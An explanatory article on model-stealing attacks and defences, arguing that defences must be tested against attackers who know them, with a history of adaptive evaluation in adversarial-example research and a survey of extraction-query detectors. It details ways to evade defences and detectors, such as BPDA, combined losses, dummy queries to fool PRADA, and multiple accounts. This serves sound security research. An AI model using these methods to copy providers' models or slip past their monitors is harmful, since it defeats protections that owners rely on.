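# Model-stealing attackers who know the defence

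## Model stealing, its defences and what it means to know the defence

In model stealing, or model extraction, an attacker copies a machine-learning model's behaviour just by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. Many companies keep a trained model on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns the model's outputs. Customers never see the model's parameters, but one who collects enough outputs can train a second model on them that may do much the same job. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives. Thieves want the product without the cost of developing it, while other attackers want a copy they can study in private, for instance to find inputs that will fool the original.

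The deployed model is called the target model (also victim or teacher), and the copy is called the substitute model (also surrogate, clone or student). Researchers have proposed many ways to stop the copying or to prove it afterwards. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) surveyed more than 100 papers on attacks and defences and concluded that attackers can fool many of the defences, while others work only under specific conditions. One such condition is that the attacker does not know about the defence, which may fail against someone who has read the paper describing it.

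### How an attacker trains a copy

The attacker first gathers inputs. For an image classifier these may be pictures of the kind on which the target was trained, pictures of something else entirely, or synthetic pictures from a generator. The attacker then sends them to the target, stores each answer beside its input, and trains the substitute on the resulting pairs. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the last step as a formula. With inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and the target's answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the attacker looks for the parameters

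$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i, \theta).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the substitute's output on $x_i$ is from the recorded answer $y_i$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the sum. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that the target supplies the labels.

Stealing a language model follows the same procedure, with prompts as the inputs and texts as the answers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, divide the process into query acquisition, interaction with the target, training and evaluation. They also mark a point between interaction and training at which the attacker can rewrite the collected texts. The provider has no control over what happens at that point.

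How much an attacker learns from one query depends on the form of the answer. A hard label names only the predicted class ("cat"). Confidence scores give a probability for every class. The difference can be very large for simple models, as *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) showed for logistic regression, a classifier that computes $f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + \beta)$ from $d$ input features, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An attacker who sees the exact score can undo $\sigma$ and obtain

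$$w \cdot x + \beta = \sigma^{-1}(f(x)),$$

a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns. Some $d+1$ independent queries therefore recover the whole model. In the experiments this took 41 queries on average, and on Google's platform of the time the attack would have cost less than ten US cents. A hard label reveals only on which side of the boundary the input falls, so the equation is no longer available. Withholding the scores does not end the matter, though. Attackers who hold suitable data can train good substitutes for much larger models from hard labels alone.

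### Measuring the copy

Two measures recur throughout the literature. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, define them over $N$ test inputs, with $f$ for the target, $\hat{f}$ for the substitute and $y_i$ for the true label:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{f}(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{f}(x_i) = f(x_i)].$$

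The bracketed term equals 1 when the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the substitute gets right, and fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the target. The two can differ when the target is wrong. If the target mistakes a wolf for a dog, a substitute that answers "wolf" gains accuracy but loses fidelity. A thief will usually prefer accuracy, but an attacker who wants to practise attacks on the copy needs fidelity, because the copy is useful for practice only to the extent that it shares the target's mistakes.

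Fidelity is also limited in practice. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on the same labelled images of clothing, varying only the random elements of training, and the models agreed on about 93.4% of test images. Fixing the random seeds raised this to only 93.7%. In their experiment, even an attacker with the target's training set would have met that limit.

For text, "the same answer" needs a looser definition, so Liu and colleagues use a score of similarity in meaning. One attack in their comparison, Model Leeching, keeps only the answer it parses from each response. Its substitute averaged 61.05% accuracy on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, almost the same as the best attack's 61.12%, but its fidelity score was 0.073, while the highest was 0.349. A defence could therefore look strong or useless against this attack depending on whether one measures fidelity or accuracy.

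Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by its query budget, the largest number of queries the attacker can send. Oliynyk and colleagues caution that the budgets in published papers are limits the experimenters chose, and that an attack may have needed far fewer queries. Budgets also mean little unless the paper states what data the attacker had. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Jagielski and colleagues trained a substitute to 87.98% accuracy with 250 queries by also using unlabelled images from the right source. Training only on the answers to 4,000 queries gave 86.51%. Attacks that use no real images have taken up to 20 million queries against targets trained on the same collection.

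### The families of defence

Query detectors act first, inspecting incoming queries and flagging those that look like extraction so that the provider can block the account or change what it receives. PRADA, an early detector, is based on the assumption that the distances between an ordinary customer's queries follow a normal distribution, while those between an attacker's mix of natural and synthetic inputs do not.

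Output perturbation alters the model's answers so that they still serve the customer but make poor training data for a copy. For example, the provider can distort a classifier's confidence scores without changing the top class. Anti-distillation applies the same method to a language model's text. Any such change risks lowering quality for honest customers.

Ownership tests try to identify stolen copies after the fact rather than prevent the copying. The provider checks a suspect model for a watermark, which is a pattern planted so that copies inherit it, or for a fingerprint, which is a trait the target already had. These tests require access to the suspect model, so they offer no protection against an attacker who keeps the copy private and uses it only to prepare further attacks.

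A smaller group of defences only makes querying harder. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) make every customer solve a puzzle before reading an answer. The server issues a string, and the customer must find a suffix such that a hash of the two together begins with $k$ zero bits. This takes $2^k$ attempts on average, while the server can check a solution with a single hash. The server sets the difficulty for each customer according to how much information the answers are estimated to leak. To estimate this, a group of models trained on the provider's data votes on each query, and disagreement among them counts as a sign of high leakage. The server adds up the leakage, compares it with the expected total for an ordinary customer after the same number of queries, and increases the puzzle time exponentially with the difference.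 The paper sets the rate so that an ordinary customer's total time would at most double.

The defence greatly slows attackers who query with unsuitable inputs, but barely affects the best-equipped ones. On CIFAR-10, the running time for an attacker who sent 9,000 images from a different collection rose from 148 seconds to about 23,900. For an attacker with images of the right kind, it rose from 132 seconds to 163, and the attacker trained a substitute model with 91.7% accuracy.

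### Two meanings of "adaptive"

The literature uses "adaptive" in two senses. In the older sense, an attack is adaptive when the attacker chooses later queries based on earlier answers. The logistic-regression attack is non-adaptive in this sense, since the attacker can submit all $d+1$ queries as one batch. One of the attacks that Dziedzic and colleagues ran is adaptive. It sends 1,000 queries, trains the substitute, selects the next 1,000 inputs by how uncertain the model is about them, and repeats. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such refinement as a way to reduce the total number of queries. This kind of adaptation is unrelated to defences, since the attacker would proceed in the same way against an unprotected model.

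In the second usage, an attack is adaptive when its designer has changed it because of a particular defence. The proof-of-work paper also contains an example of this. Its puzzles get harder when the provider's models give different answers for an input. The paper therefore introduces EntropyRev, an attack that reverses the earlier selection rule and sends the inputs with the least uncertainty. Its queries took less computation than randomly chosen ones, but the substitute's accuracy fell in most cases. Inputs on which every model gives the same answer take little computation because their answers carry little information, which also makes them weak training data.

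The same paper's results table also lists an attack named KnockoffAdaptive, which is adaptive only in the first sense. The word "adaptive" in a table or an abstract therefore doesn't show that anyone tested the defence against an attacker who knew it. From here on, "adaptive attack" is meant only in the second sense.

### What the attacker may know

Research on model stealing has detailed lists of what an attacker may know, but they leave out knowledge of the defence. Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and sorted the attackers by their knowledge of the target's training data, outputs and architecture, which gives 24 combinations. They also recommend recording the use of pre-trained models. The scheme of Jagielski and colleagues covers the task, the target's construction and training, and the detail in its answers. Both schemes omit the defence understandably,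 since they were made to classify attacks. As a result, researchers can give an attacker the target's architecture and original data, call that attacker strong, and still assume it does not know a defence is running.

Knowledge of the defence needs a scale of its own. Four levels are enough for most purposes.

| Level | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Nothing about any defence | Run a standard attack |
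| Aware | That some defence exists | Take general precautions, such as rewriting answers or using several accounts |
| Knows the method | The algorithm, but not its keys or thresholds | Rebuild the defence privately and rehearse against it |
| Knows everything | The algorithm, keys and thresholds | Predict how the defence will treat each query or copy |

*Let Them Steal* (2026) works at the first level. It proposes a honeypot, a trap that leads attackers to use their queries on knowledge that is useless to the copy. It defines extraction as a game in which the attacker knows the task and the query budget but nothing about the defence, which is a strong assumption for a trap because an attacker who knows about a trap may be able to avoid it.

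In Liu and colleagues' adaptive attacks, the attacker paraphrases the target's answers, or translates them into French and back, before training on them. The attacker has no access to secret keys, watermark rules or detector thresholds, and never sees the undefended answers. Although the rewriting is aimed at watermarks, an attacker who doesn't know the watermark's rules is closer to the second level than to the third. An attacker who only suspects a defence can also use multiple accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that their system could counter this by pricing each query separately, but they left building and testing this to future work.

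EntropyRev belongs to the third level because its designers know how the provider sets the cost of a query and approximate that cost with their own measure. For the fourth level, they built WorstCase, an attack with access to the exact cost the provider would assign to each query. WorstCase gained little because costs hardly vary among images of the right kind, so choosing between them could not save much.

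### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long judged a system by assuming that the attacker knows how it works. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a military cipher stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole apparatus. Only the key, a short piece of information that the correspondents can change at will, should need to be secret. By this standard, the third level on the scale above is the minimum.

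The reasoning is practical. Many people know a method, including its designers, its operators, former employees and anyone who has read the publication. Replacing a leaked method takes months, whereas a key can have few holders and a new one takes moments to generate. A random 128-bit key also leaves an attacker with a known number of possibilities, $2^{128}$, but nobody can put a comparable figure on the chance that a competent engineer will guess which algorithm a provider uses.

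The principle also applies to model stealing, but not every secret in a defence counts as a key. If a provider derives a watermark from a long random seed, the seed is a key. A detector's threshold is a weaker secret, because an attacker may be able to find it by sending queries and noting when the blocking starts.

*On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) describes an intermediate case, a defence for encoders, which are models that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The provider secretly chooses an image transformation, which was rotation in the paper's experiment, and trains the encoder so that its output reveals how far an image has been turned. Copies inherited this trait strongly enough for a statistical test to identify them, whereas an independently trained encoder would do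 no better than chance. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that the defence depends on the attacker not guessing the transformation. They expected that removing the trait would take about as many resources as training from scratch, but left a full test to later work. They may be right, but the transformation is easy to guess, because few are in common use and an attacker who knows the method could try each one.

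### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Let $S(A, D)$ be the substitute's score, its accuracy or fidelity, when attack $A$ is used against defence $D$ with a fixed query budget and fixed data access. For an ownership test, the score must also reflect detection, for example by giving a score of zero to any copy that the test identifies. If the defence has a secret key, $S$ is the average over randomly drawn keys.

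Now let $\mathcal{A}_0$ be the attacks that someone might choose in ignorance of $D$, and $\mathcal{A}_D$ the attacks that may depend on $D$. Informed attackers are free to disregard what they know, so $\mathcal{A}_D$ contains everything in $\mathcal{A}_0$. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, and therefore

$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_0} S(A, D) \;\le\; \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_D} S(A, D).$$

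An experiment tries only a few of the attacks on the left-hand side. If a defence holds five standard attacks to 40% accuracy, an informed attacker can reach at least 40%. The experiment does not show how much higher such an attacker could go, although readers will naturally take the 40% as the level of protection the defence provides.

Adding adaptive attacks either raises the figure, bringing it closer to the true maximum, or leaves it unchanged. It remains a lower bound, since someone may yet devise a better attack. Dropping the standard attacks from the comparison could loosen the bound. In the proof-of-work experiments on CIFAR-10, the most accurate substitute came from an attacker who had 8,000 queries and a stock of suitable unlabelled images, and who did not take the defence into account. Testing only the two adaptive attacks, EntropyRev and WorstCase, would have made the defence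 look better than it is.

One attack that produces a good copy is enough to refute a claim that a defence protects against attackers with that level of knowledge. Failed attacks don't prove the claim, however many there are, because setting an upper limit on how good a copy an attacker can make requires a mathematical argument that covers every permitted attack.

The gap between the two sides of the inequality can be wide even when the attacker adapts very little. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat anti-distillation as a contest between a provider, who chooses which version of the model to release, and an attacker, who chooses how to weight the released texts in training:

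$$\min_{R \,:\, d(R, T) \le \varepsilon} \;\; \max_{W \,:\, d(W, R) \le \rho} \;\; \text{average of } v(x, y) \text{ over } W.$$

Here $T$ is the original model, $R$ is the released one, and $W$ is the mix of texts on which the attacker trains. The function $v(x,y)$ gives the value of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as training material, and $d$ measures how far one distribution of answers is from another (the paper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over prompts). The provider may move $R$ away from $T$ only within a margin $\varepsilon$, so that customers still get a usable product. The attacker may shift $W$ away from $R$ only within a margin $\rho$. At $\rho = 0$ the attacker trains on everything alike, which is how researchers had usually tested these defences. A larger $\rho$ gives the attacker more options and can never lower the value the attacker obtains, so the same inequality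 holds here, with $\rho$ as an adjustable parameter.

In experiments on two collections of mathematics problems, attackers who gave more weight to the most useful texts trained students that were roughly 50% more accurate, in relative terms, than students trained passively on the output of the same leading defences, without sending additional queries. Allouah and colleagues describe these results as a lower bound, because a more elaborate attacker could also reweight the texts. They also warn of a cycle in which each new defence is tested only against the weak attacker its designers had in mind. This pattern is already familiar from research on evasion attacks, which alter an input slightly so that a model misclassifies it.

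## How research on evasion attacks came to require adaptive testing

Researchers call the altered input in an evasion attack an adversarial example. In laboratory studies, the input is usually an image and the attacker has a complete copy of the model, including its parameters, so finding an adversarial example is largely mechanical. The attacker defines a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to a wrong answer, and computes its gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly and recomputes the gradient, often hundreds of times.

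Researchers proposed many defences against this search, and most failed soon after publication. By 2017 several groups had switched to trying to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of making models classify them correctly.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker from the earlier scale: one unaware of the detector, one who knew only its method, and one who knew everything about it.

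Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against the unaware attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack. A detector that reads the inner layers of the classifier had caught 99% of the adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of ordinary images.

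None of the ten detectors withstood the fully informed attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Two of the ten were neural networks trained to recognise altered images of handwritten digits. They caught about 98% of the unaware attacker's images, but the informed attacker evaded both every time, though this required changing the images about 10% more.

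Another detector depended on a quirk of the data. It checked digit images for unusual statistical components, and adversarial digits did differ from natural ones, because standard attacks happened to disturb the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in natural digits. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank borders, there was no detectable difference. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could remove the difference in digit images by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

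### Adding the detector to the attack's loss

Carlini and Wagner's standard attack looks for an image $x'$ close to the original $x$ that the model assigns to a chosen wrong class $t$. It minimises

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the model's raw score for class $i$, before conversion into a probability. The loss $\ell$ falls as the score for class $t$ rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and stops falling once class $t$ leads by $\kappa$. The weight $c$ balances the two aims, so the attack searches for a value large enough to change the label but small enough to limit the change to the image.

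Nothing in this formula refers to a detector. One of the ten, based on kernel density estimation, computes a score $K(x)$ for how closely an input resembles training images of the predicted class, as represented in the network's last hidden layer, and rejects inputs with low scores. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert^2 + c \cdot \big(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\big), \qquad \ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log K(x') - \epsilon,\; 0\big).$$

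They set $\epsilon$ to the median of $-\log K$ over the training images, so the penalty is zero once $x'$ looks more typical than half of them. The attack first fooled the classifier and then adjusted the result until the detector accepted it. This worked on the digits, but the average distance from the original rose from 2.05 to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice the change. On CIFAR-10 the detector failed even against attacks that weren't adapted to it, because 80% of adversarial examples scored as more typical than the images they came from.

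A combined loss can also fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence. Another detector runs the classifier 30 times with random neurons switched off and rejects an input if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the images Carlini and Wagner made with their first combined loss. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that the defence survived an adaptive attack. They traced the failure to their own loss, which measured the variation in probabilities. These differ by orders of magnitude, so no single value of $c$ could balance the terms. They then drew several fixed versions of the randomised network and added up the ordinary loss on each, looking for an image that fooled them all. This succeeded 98% of the time. They still rated the defence the best of the ten, since on CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, though still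 invisible to people.

### When the attack fails to run

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that attacks were failing for similar reasons across much of the field (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018). They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose creators claimed without proof that they resisted attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence leaves the attacker without a useful gradient to follow. They broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples, and the claims made for them held up.

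Gradient-based attacks use the model's gradients to decide how to change an input. When a defence rounds its inputs, those gradients become zero almost everywhere, so the search stalls even though adversarial examples still exist. Random choices inside the defence have a similar effect, because the gradient for one draw may be wrong for the next. Long internal loops do too, because they can make gradients vanish or explode. In a results table, an attack that stalled looks the same as one that searched thoroughly and found nothing.

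To get past rounding and similar steps, Athalye and colleagues replaced them with a smooth approximation, but only when computing the gradient. Suppose the defence passes each image through a cleaning step $g$, such as JPEG compression, before the classifier $f$ sees it. The step has no useful derivative, but its output resembles its input, $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker therefore runs the image through $g$ as usual and, when working backwards to find the gradient, treats $g$ as if it had changed nothing:

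$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x = \hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x = g(\hat{x})}.$$

Each step is slightly off, but over many iterations the errors matter little. The paper names the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.

Where the output of a step does not resemble its input, the attacker needs another substitute. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, turns the brightness $x$ of a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, into $l$ digits. Digit $k$ is 1 if $x > k/l$ and 0 otherwise, so with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually alters no digit, which leaves the gradient at zero. For the backward computation, Athalye and colleagues used the ramp

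$$\hat{\tau}_k(x) = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big),$$

which rises gradually once $x$ passes $k/l$ and so has a slope to follow. The forward computation kept the real encoding. In their experience, using the approximation in both directions worked far less well or not at all.

The paper that introduced thermometer encoding tested it with an attack designed for it. When each pixel could change by at most 0.031, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels, this attack left the model with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. BPDA reduced that to 0%. Another version combined the encoding with adversarial training, but it had trained against the weaker attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 30% under BPDA, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved by itself.

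An attacker averages the gradient over many random draws when a defence uses randomness. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers considered an attack over a larger set of random choices computationally impossible. The averaging attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Some of the original papers contained signs that their attacks were faulty. Adversarial examples made on a different model cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, while the attack with full access left it at 80%. Since extra knowledge cannot weaken the best available attack, the attack with full access must not have been working properly. Athalye and colleagues list other symptoms, such as a single large step beating many small ones, or random guessing finding adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.

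### From case studies to guidelines

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this experience into recommendations in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Researchers should state the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they should assume that the attacker knows the method. Any secret the defence keeps must be easy to replace and impossible to learn through queries. A fixed random vector added to every output would not qualify, because an attacker who can predict the normal output can subtract it from the actual output to recover the vector.

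Carlini and colleagues saw no reason to study attackers who are unaware of the defence as a threat in their own right. Surviving such an attacker is a bare minimum. The 2017 study had included one only to show that some detectors failed even against that attacker, and its authors regretted not saying so clearly, since later papers might cite the study to support weak tests.

Much of the checklist tests the attack rather than the defence. If doubling the number of iterations finds more adversarial examples, the attack stopped too early. If a defence uses randomness, the attack should succeed once the experimenter fixes the random choices. When the permitted change is very large, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing, because a limit of 0.5 per pixel lets the attacker turn any picture into uniform grey. The guidelines also warn that a worthless defence could pass every item on the list.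 By their estimate, only one paper re-examined existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

### Thirteen defences that had mostly passed adaptive tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and almost all by 2020. To check whether these improved tests were good enough, they chose thirteen recent defences from three major conferences, covering a range of ideas. All thirteen were weaker than claimed. The table gives five cases, all on CIFAR-10 and all limiting changes to about 8 brightness levels per pixel.

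| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack | Weakness in the earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Followed gradients valid only in a minute region around each image |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Lost its gradients to numerical instability |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished failures instead of the gradient at each step |
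| ME-Net, with adversarial training | About 50% | 32% | Did not average over the defence's random choices |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | Tried to fool every detector when one was enough |

The figure for mixup inference is close to the 42.5% that the same model reached without the defence, so nearly all of the apparent benefit came from testing with a weak attack. The paper on error-correcting codes had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey, and took this as evidence that the gradients were sound.

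Asymmetrical adversarial training is the more troubling case because, to Tramèr and colleagues, its designers seemed to have done everything right. The defence trains a separate detector for each class and consults only the one for the class the classifier predicts. The designers tested it with an attack that first fooled the classifier and then raised the scores of all the other classes' detectors. The attack could change the input only slightly, and it used those changes on detectors the defence would never consult. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and targeted only that class's detector.

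The 2020 study is also more cautious about combined losses than the work of 2017. It advises attackers to leave out extra terms unless they are necessary, because every added term makes the loss harder to minimise. For one detector, which adds noise to an image and checks how the classifier's scores move, Tramèr and colleagues used a loss with no detector term in it. They took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and altered the attacked image until its raw scores matched:

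$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert Z(x') - Z(x_t) \rVert^2.$$

The detector has little basis for flagging an image that produces ordinary-looking scores. Its designers had claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks. This attack lowered the rate to 17%, and adding the effect of noise to the objective lowered it to zero.

These attacks required no new techniques. The hard part was working out which part of a defence mattered and what the loss should be, and no single strategy defeated all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Carlini co-wrote all four of these studies, so a small group of researchers did much to establish the norm, but others could check the results. The group released its attack code in 2020. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

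### What standard suites added

Many of the failed evaluations had used attacks with poor settings, such as too few iterations. Croce and Hein addressed this with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two of the attacks follow gradients with different losses, a third looks for the smallest change to the image that fools the model, and the fourth works without gradients. The user has no settings to tune, and a model gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail on it.

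*RobustBench* (2020) then provided a public leaderboard based on the suite. The leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used standard benchmark for this kind of robustness, but says it lacks undefended models for comparison. *VanillaBench* adds these models and finds that recent robust models still lose substantial accuracy on ordinary images.

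A common suite makes results comparable and exposes careless evaluations early, but it cannot account for defences invented after its attacks were chosen. Randomised defences, for instance, can disrupt gradient-following attacks and tend to defeat attacks that work without gradients, so a suite made of both kinds may overstate how robust these defences are. The leaderboard allows for this by listing two figures for each defence: its accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of its accuracy, which a stronger attack can lower. The 2022 study automated the construction of attack ensembles, but it built them from the attacks already in AutoAttack. Such a search finds better combinations of known methods but will not reveal that a new detector uses only one of its ten parts.

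### Harder testing for generative models

Adaptive testing became the accepted standard, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that many evaluations still lack rigour and that even robustness to small image changes remains largely unsolved. They expect testing to be harder still for large language models and other generative systems. Researchers can check an image classifier's output against the correct label, but someone has to judge whether a piece of text is harmful. Researchers often leave that judgement to another language model, which an attack may fool along with its target. A defence that filters its outputs with a similar judge can score almost perfectly without being safer.

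The attacker's limits are also less clear. Researchers usually allow any prompt, and in some studies the attacker can retrain the model. Gradients are a poorer guide to better attacks because text consists of discrete symbols. Companies also update their systems without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Rando and colleagues report that some language-model safeguards were weaker than their original tests suggested.

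They acknowledge a more favourable reading, in which the problems look messier because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. That may well be true, but it does not make the new results easier to compare. They propose that researchers keep studying narrow, formally defined problems alongside the realistic ones, taking small image changes as the example to follow.

### What made the norm workable

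Evasion attacks suited adaptive testing because attackers and defenders worked under the same numerical limit on changes to the input, commonly 8/255 per pixel. The guidelines required anyone claiming to have broken a defence to stay within the limit its designers had stated, which left little room to dispute whether a successful attack counted. Carlini and colleagues conceded that the limit matches real threats poorly, since an actual attacker need not keep changes small, but they defended it because it made claims precise enough to refute.

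Success was also a matter of single inputs. Each image either fools the model or does not, and a tester can combine any number of attacks by keeping the best result for each image. In the notation used earlier for accuracy, with $\mathcal{A}$ as the set of attacks tried,

$$\text{Robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i)) = y_i].$$

The minimum is 0 if any attack fools the model on image $i$. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and another on the other half, the model's accuracy is 50% against each attack separately but 0% against the two combined. Adding an attack cannot raise the combined accuracy, so a later team can build on earlier results without repeating them.

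Finally, evasion attacks are easy to retry. The attacker holds the model, so nobody counts or blocks the attempts, and on CIFAR-10 an attack with full access generally converges within 100 to 1,000 steps. Athalye and colleagues rejected artificial caps on the attacker's computing because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust. Against the error-correcting codes, Tramèr and colleagues targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, from five random starting points and for 100 steps each time. By running these 4,500 steps per image and counting any success along the way, they reduced the accuracy from just under 20% to below 5%. Retrying on this scale is practical when a new attempt takes only some extra computation, whereas each new attempt at extraction may need fresh queries and another trained substitute.

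## Detecting extraction queries, and attackers who disguise their traffic

A single extraction query often looks like an ordinary one, so most detectors record incoming queries and look for patterns across many of them. An attacker who knows this can mix in ordinary queries, spread the traffic over time or over several accounts, or choose queries that resemble normal use.

### Distances between one client's queries

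*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector designed to detect attacks that start from a few real images and generate many synthetic ones. These attacks typically create each synthetic image by moving a fixed step away from an earlier one, so the distances between queries cluster around a few values. For each new query, the detector records the distance to the nearest earlier query that the target assigned to the same class, using only a selection of the earlier queries to save memory. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards outliers and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which scores from 0 to 1 how well the remaining distances fit a normal distribution. The detector raises an alarm if the score falls below a chosen threshold.

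PRADA caught two such attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier after 120 to 140 queries, soon after they switched from real to synthetic images at query 100, and raised no false alarms. On a traffic-sign classifier, it missed an attack whose large steps happened to produce distances similar to those between natural images. A stricter threshold caught this attack but also produced many false alarms in a simulation of cars sending successive pictures of a sign as they approached it.

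Juuti and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows both the algorithm and the threshold, and who sends dummy queries to make the distances look normal. One attack on the digits needed 14,274 dummies to hide 1,600 useful queries. Across all the attacks, there were three to ten times as many dummies as useful queries. They calculated these counts from distances alone, without producing any images, so they describe them as a lower bound. Suitable images were hard to make. Random noise failed, as did natural images with added noise. A search for images that kept the score high slowed down after about 50 queries, when it had to try thousands of candidates for each one it accepted.

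An informed attacker can avoid sending dummy queries by using only natural images, because PRADA looks for traces of synthetic ones. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. With its threshold set to accept 95% of honest queries, PRADA accepted 95.5% of the attacker's. It did better on a flower classifier, where it accepted only 17.7% of an attacker's pictures of rooms. The estimate of three to ten dummies per query therefore applies to attackers who have few natural images, as Juuti and colleagues had assumed.

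SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner introduced in 2021, measures how similar an account's queries are to one another. Zhao and colleagues describe it as an encoder trained to detect the unusual patterns of similarity among extraction queries. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) write in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* that SEAT's designers reported false alarms on fewer than 0.05% of honest accounts and found that adaptive attackers needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. PRADA and SEAT were both made for images, and neither worked when Liu, Guo and Dong applied it unchanged to text queries. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, while SEAT flagged 14.3% and 15.0%.

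### Comparing queries with ordinary use

Other detectors compare incoming queries with a sample of what the provider considers normal. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes VarDetect, which uses the target's training data as the sample. Its main component is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image to a short list of numbers (here 32) from which it can approximately rebuild the image. Pal and colleagues trained it on the target's data and on noisy versions of the same images, to place the two groups in separate regions of the compressed, or latent, space. The training required no attack examples. VarDetect keeps each user's last 100 queries and raises an alarm when their positions in latent space differ too much from those of the training data.

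It measures the difference by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic for judging whether two samples come from the same distribution. Let $k(x, y)$ be a similarity score that is highest for identical inputs and falls towards zero as they move apart. For queries $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and reference inputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the usual estimate of its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j).$$

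The first two terms are the average similarities within each sample, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between the two samples. The result is close to zero when both samples come from the same distribution. VarDetect uses a close variant of this estimate, without the square.

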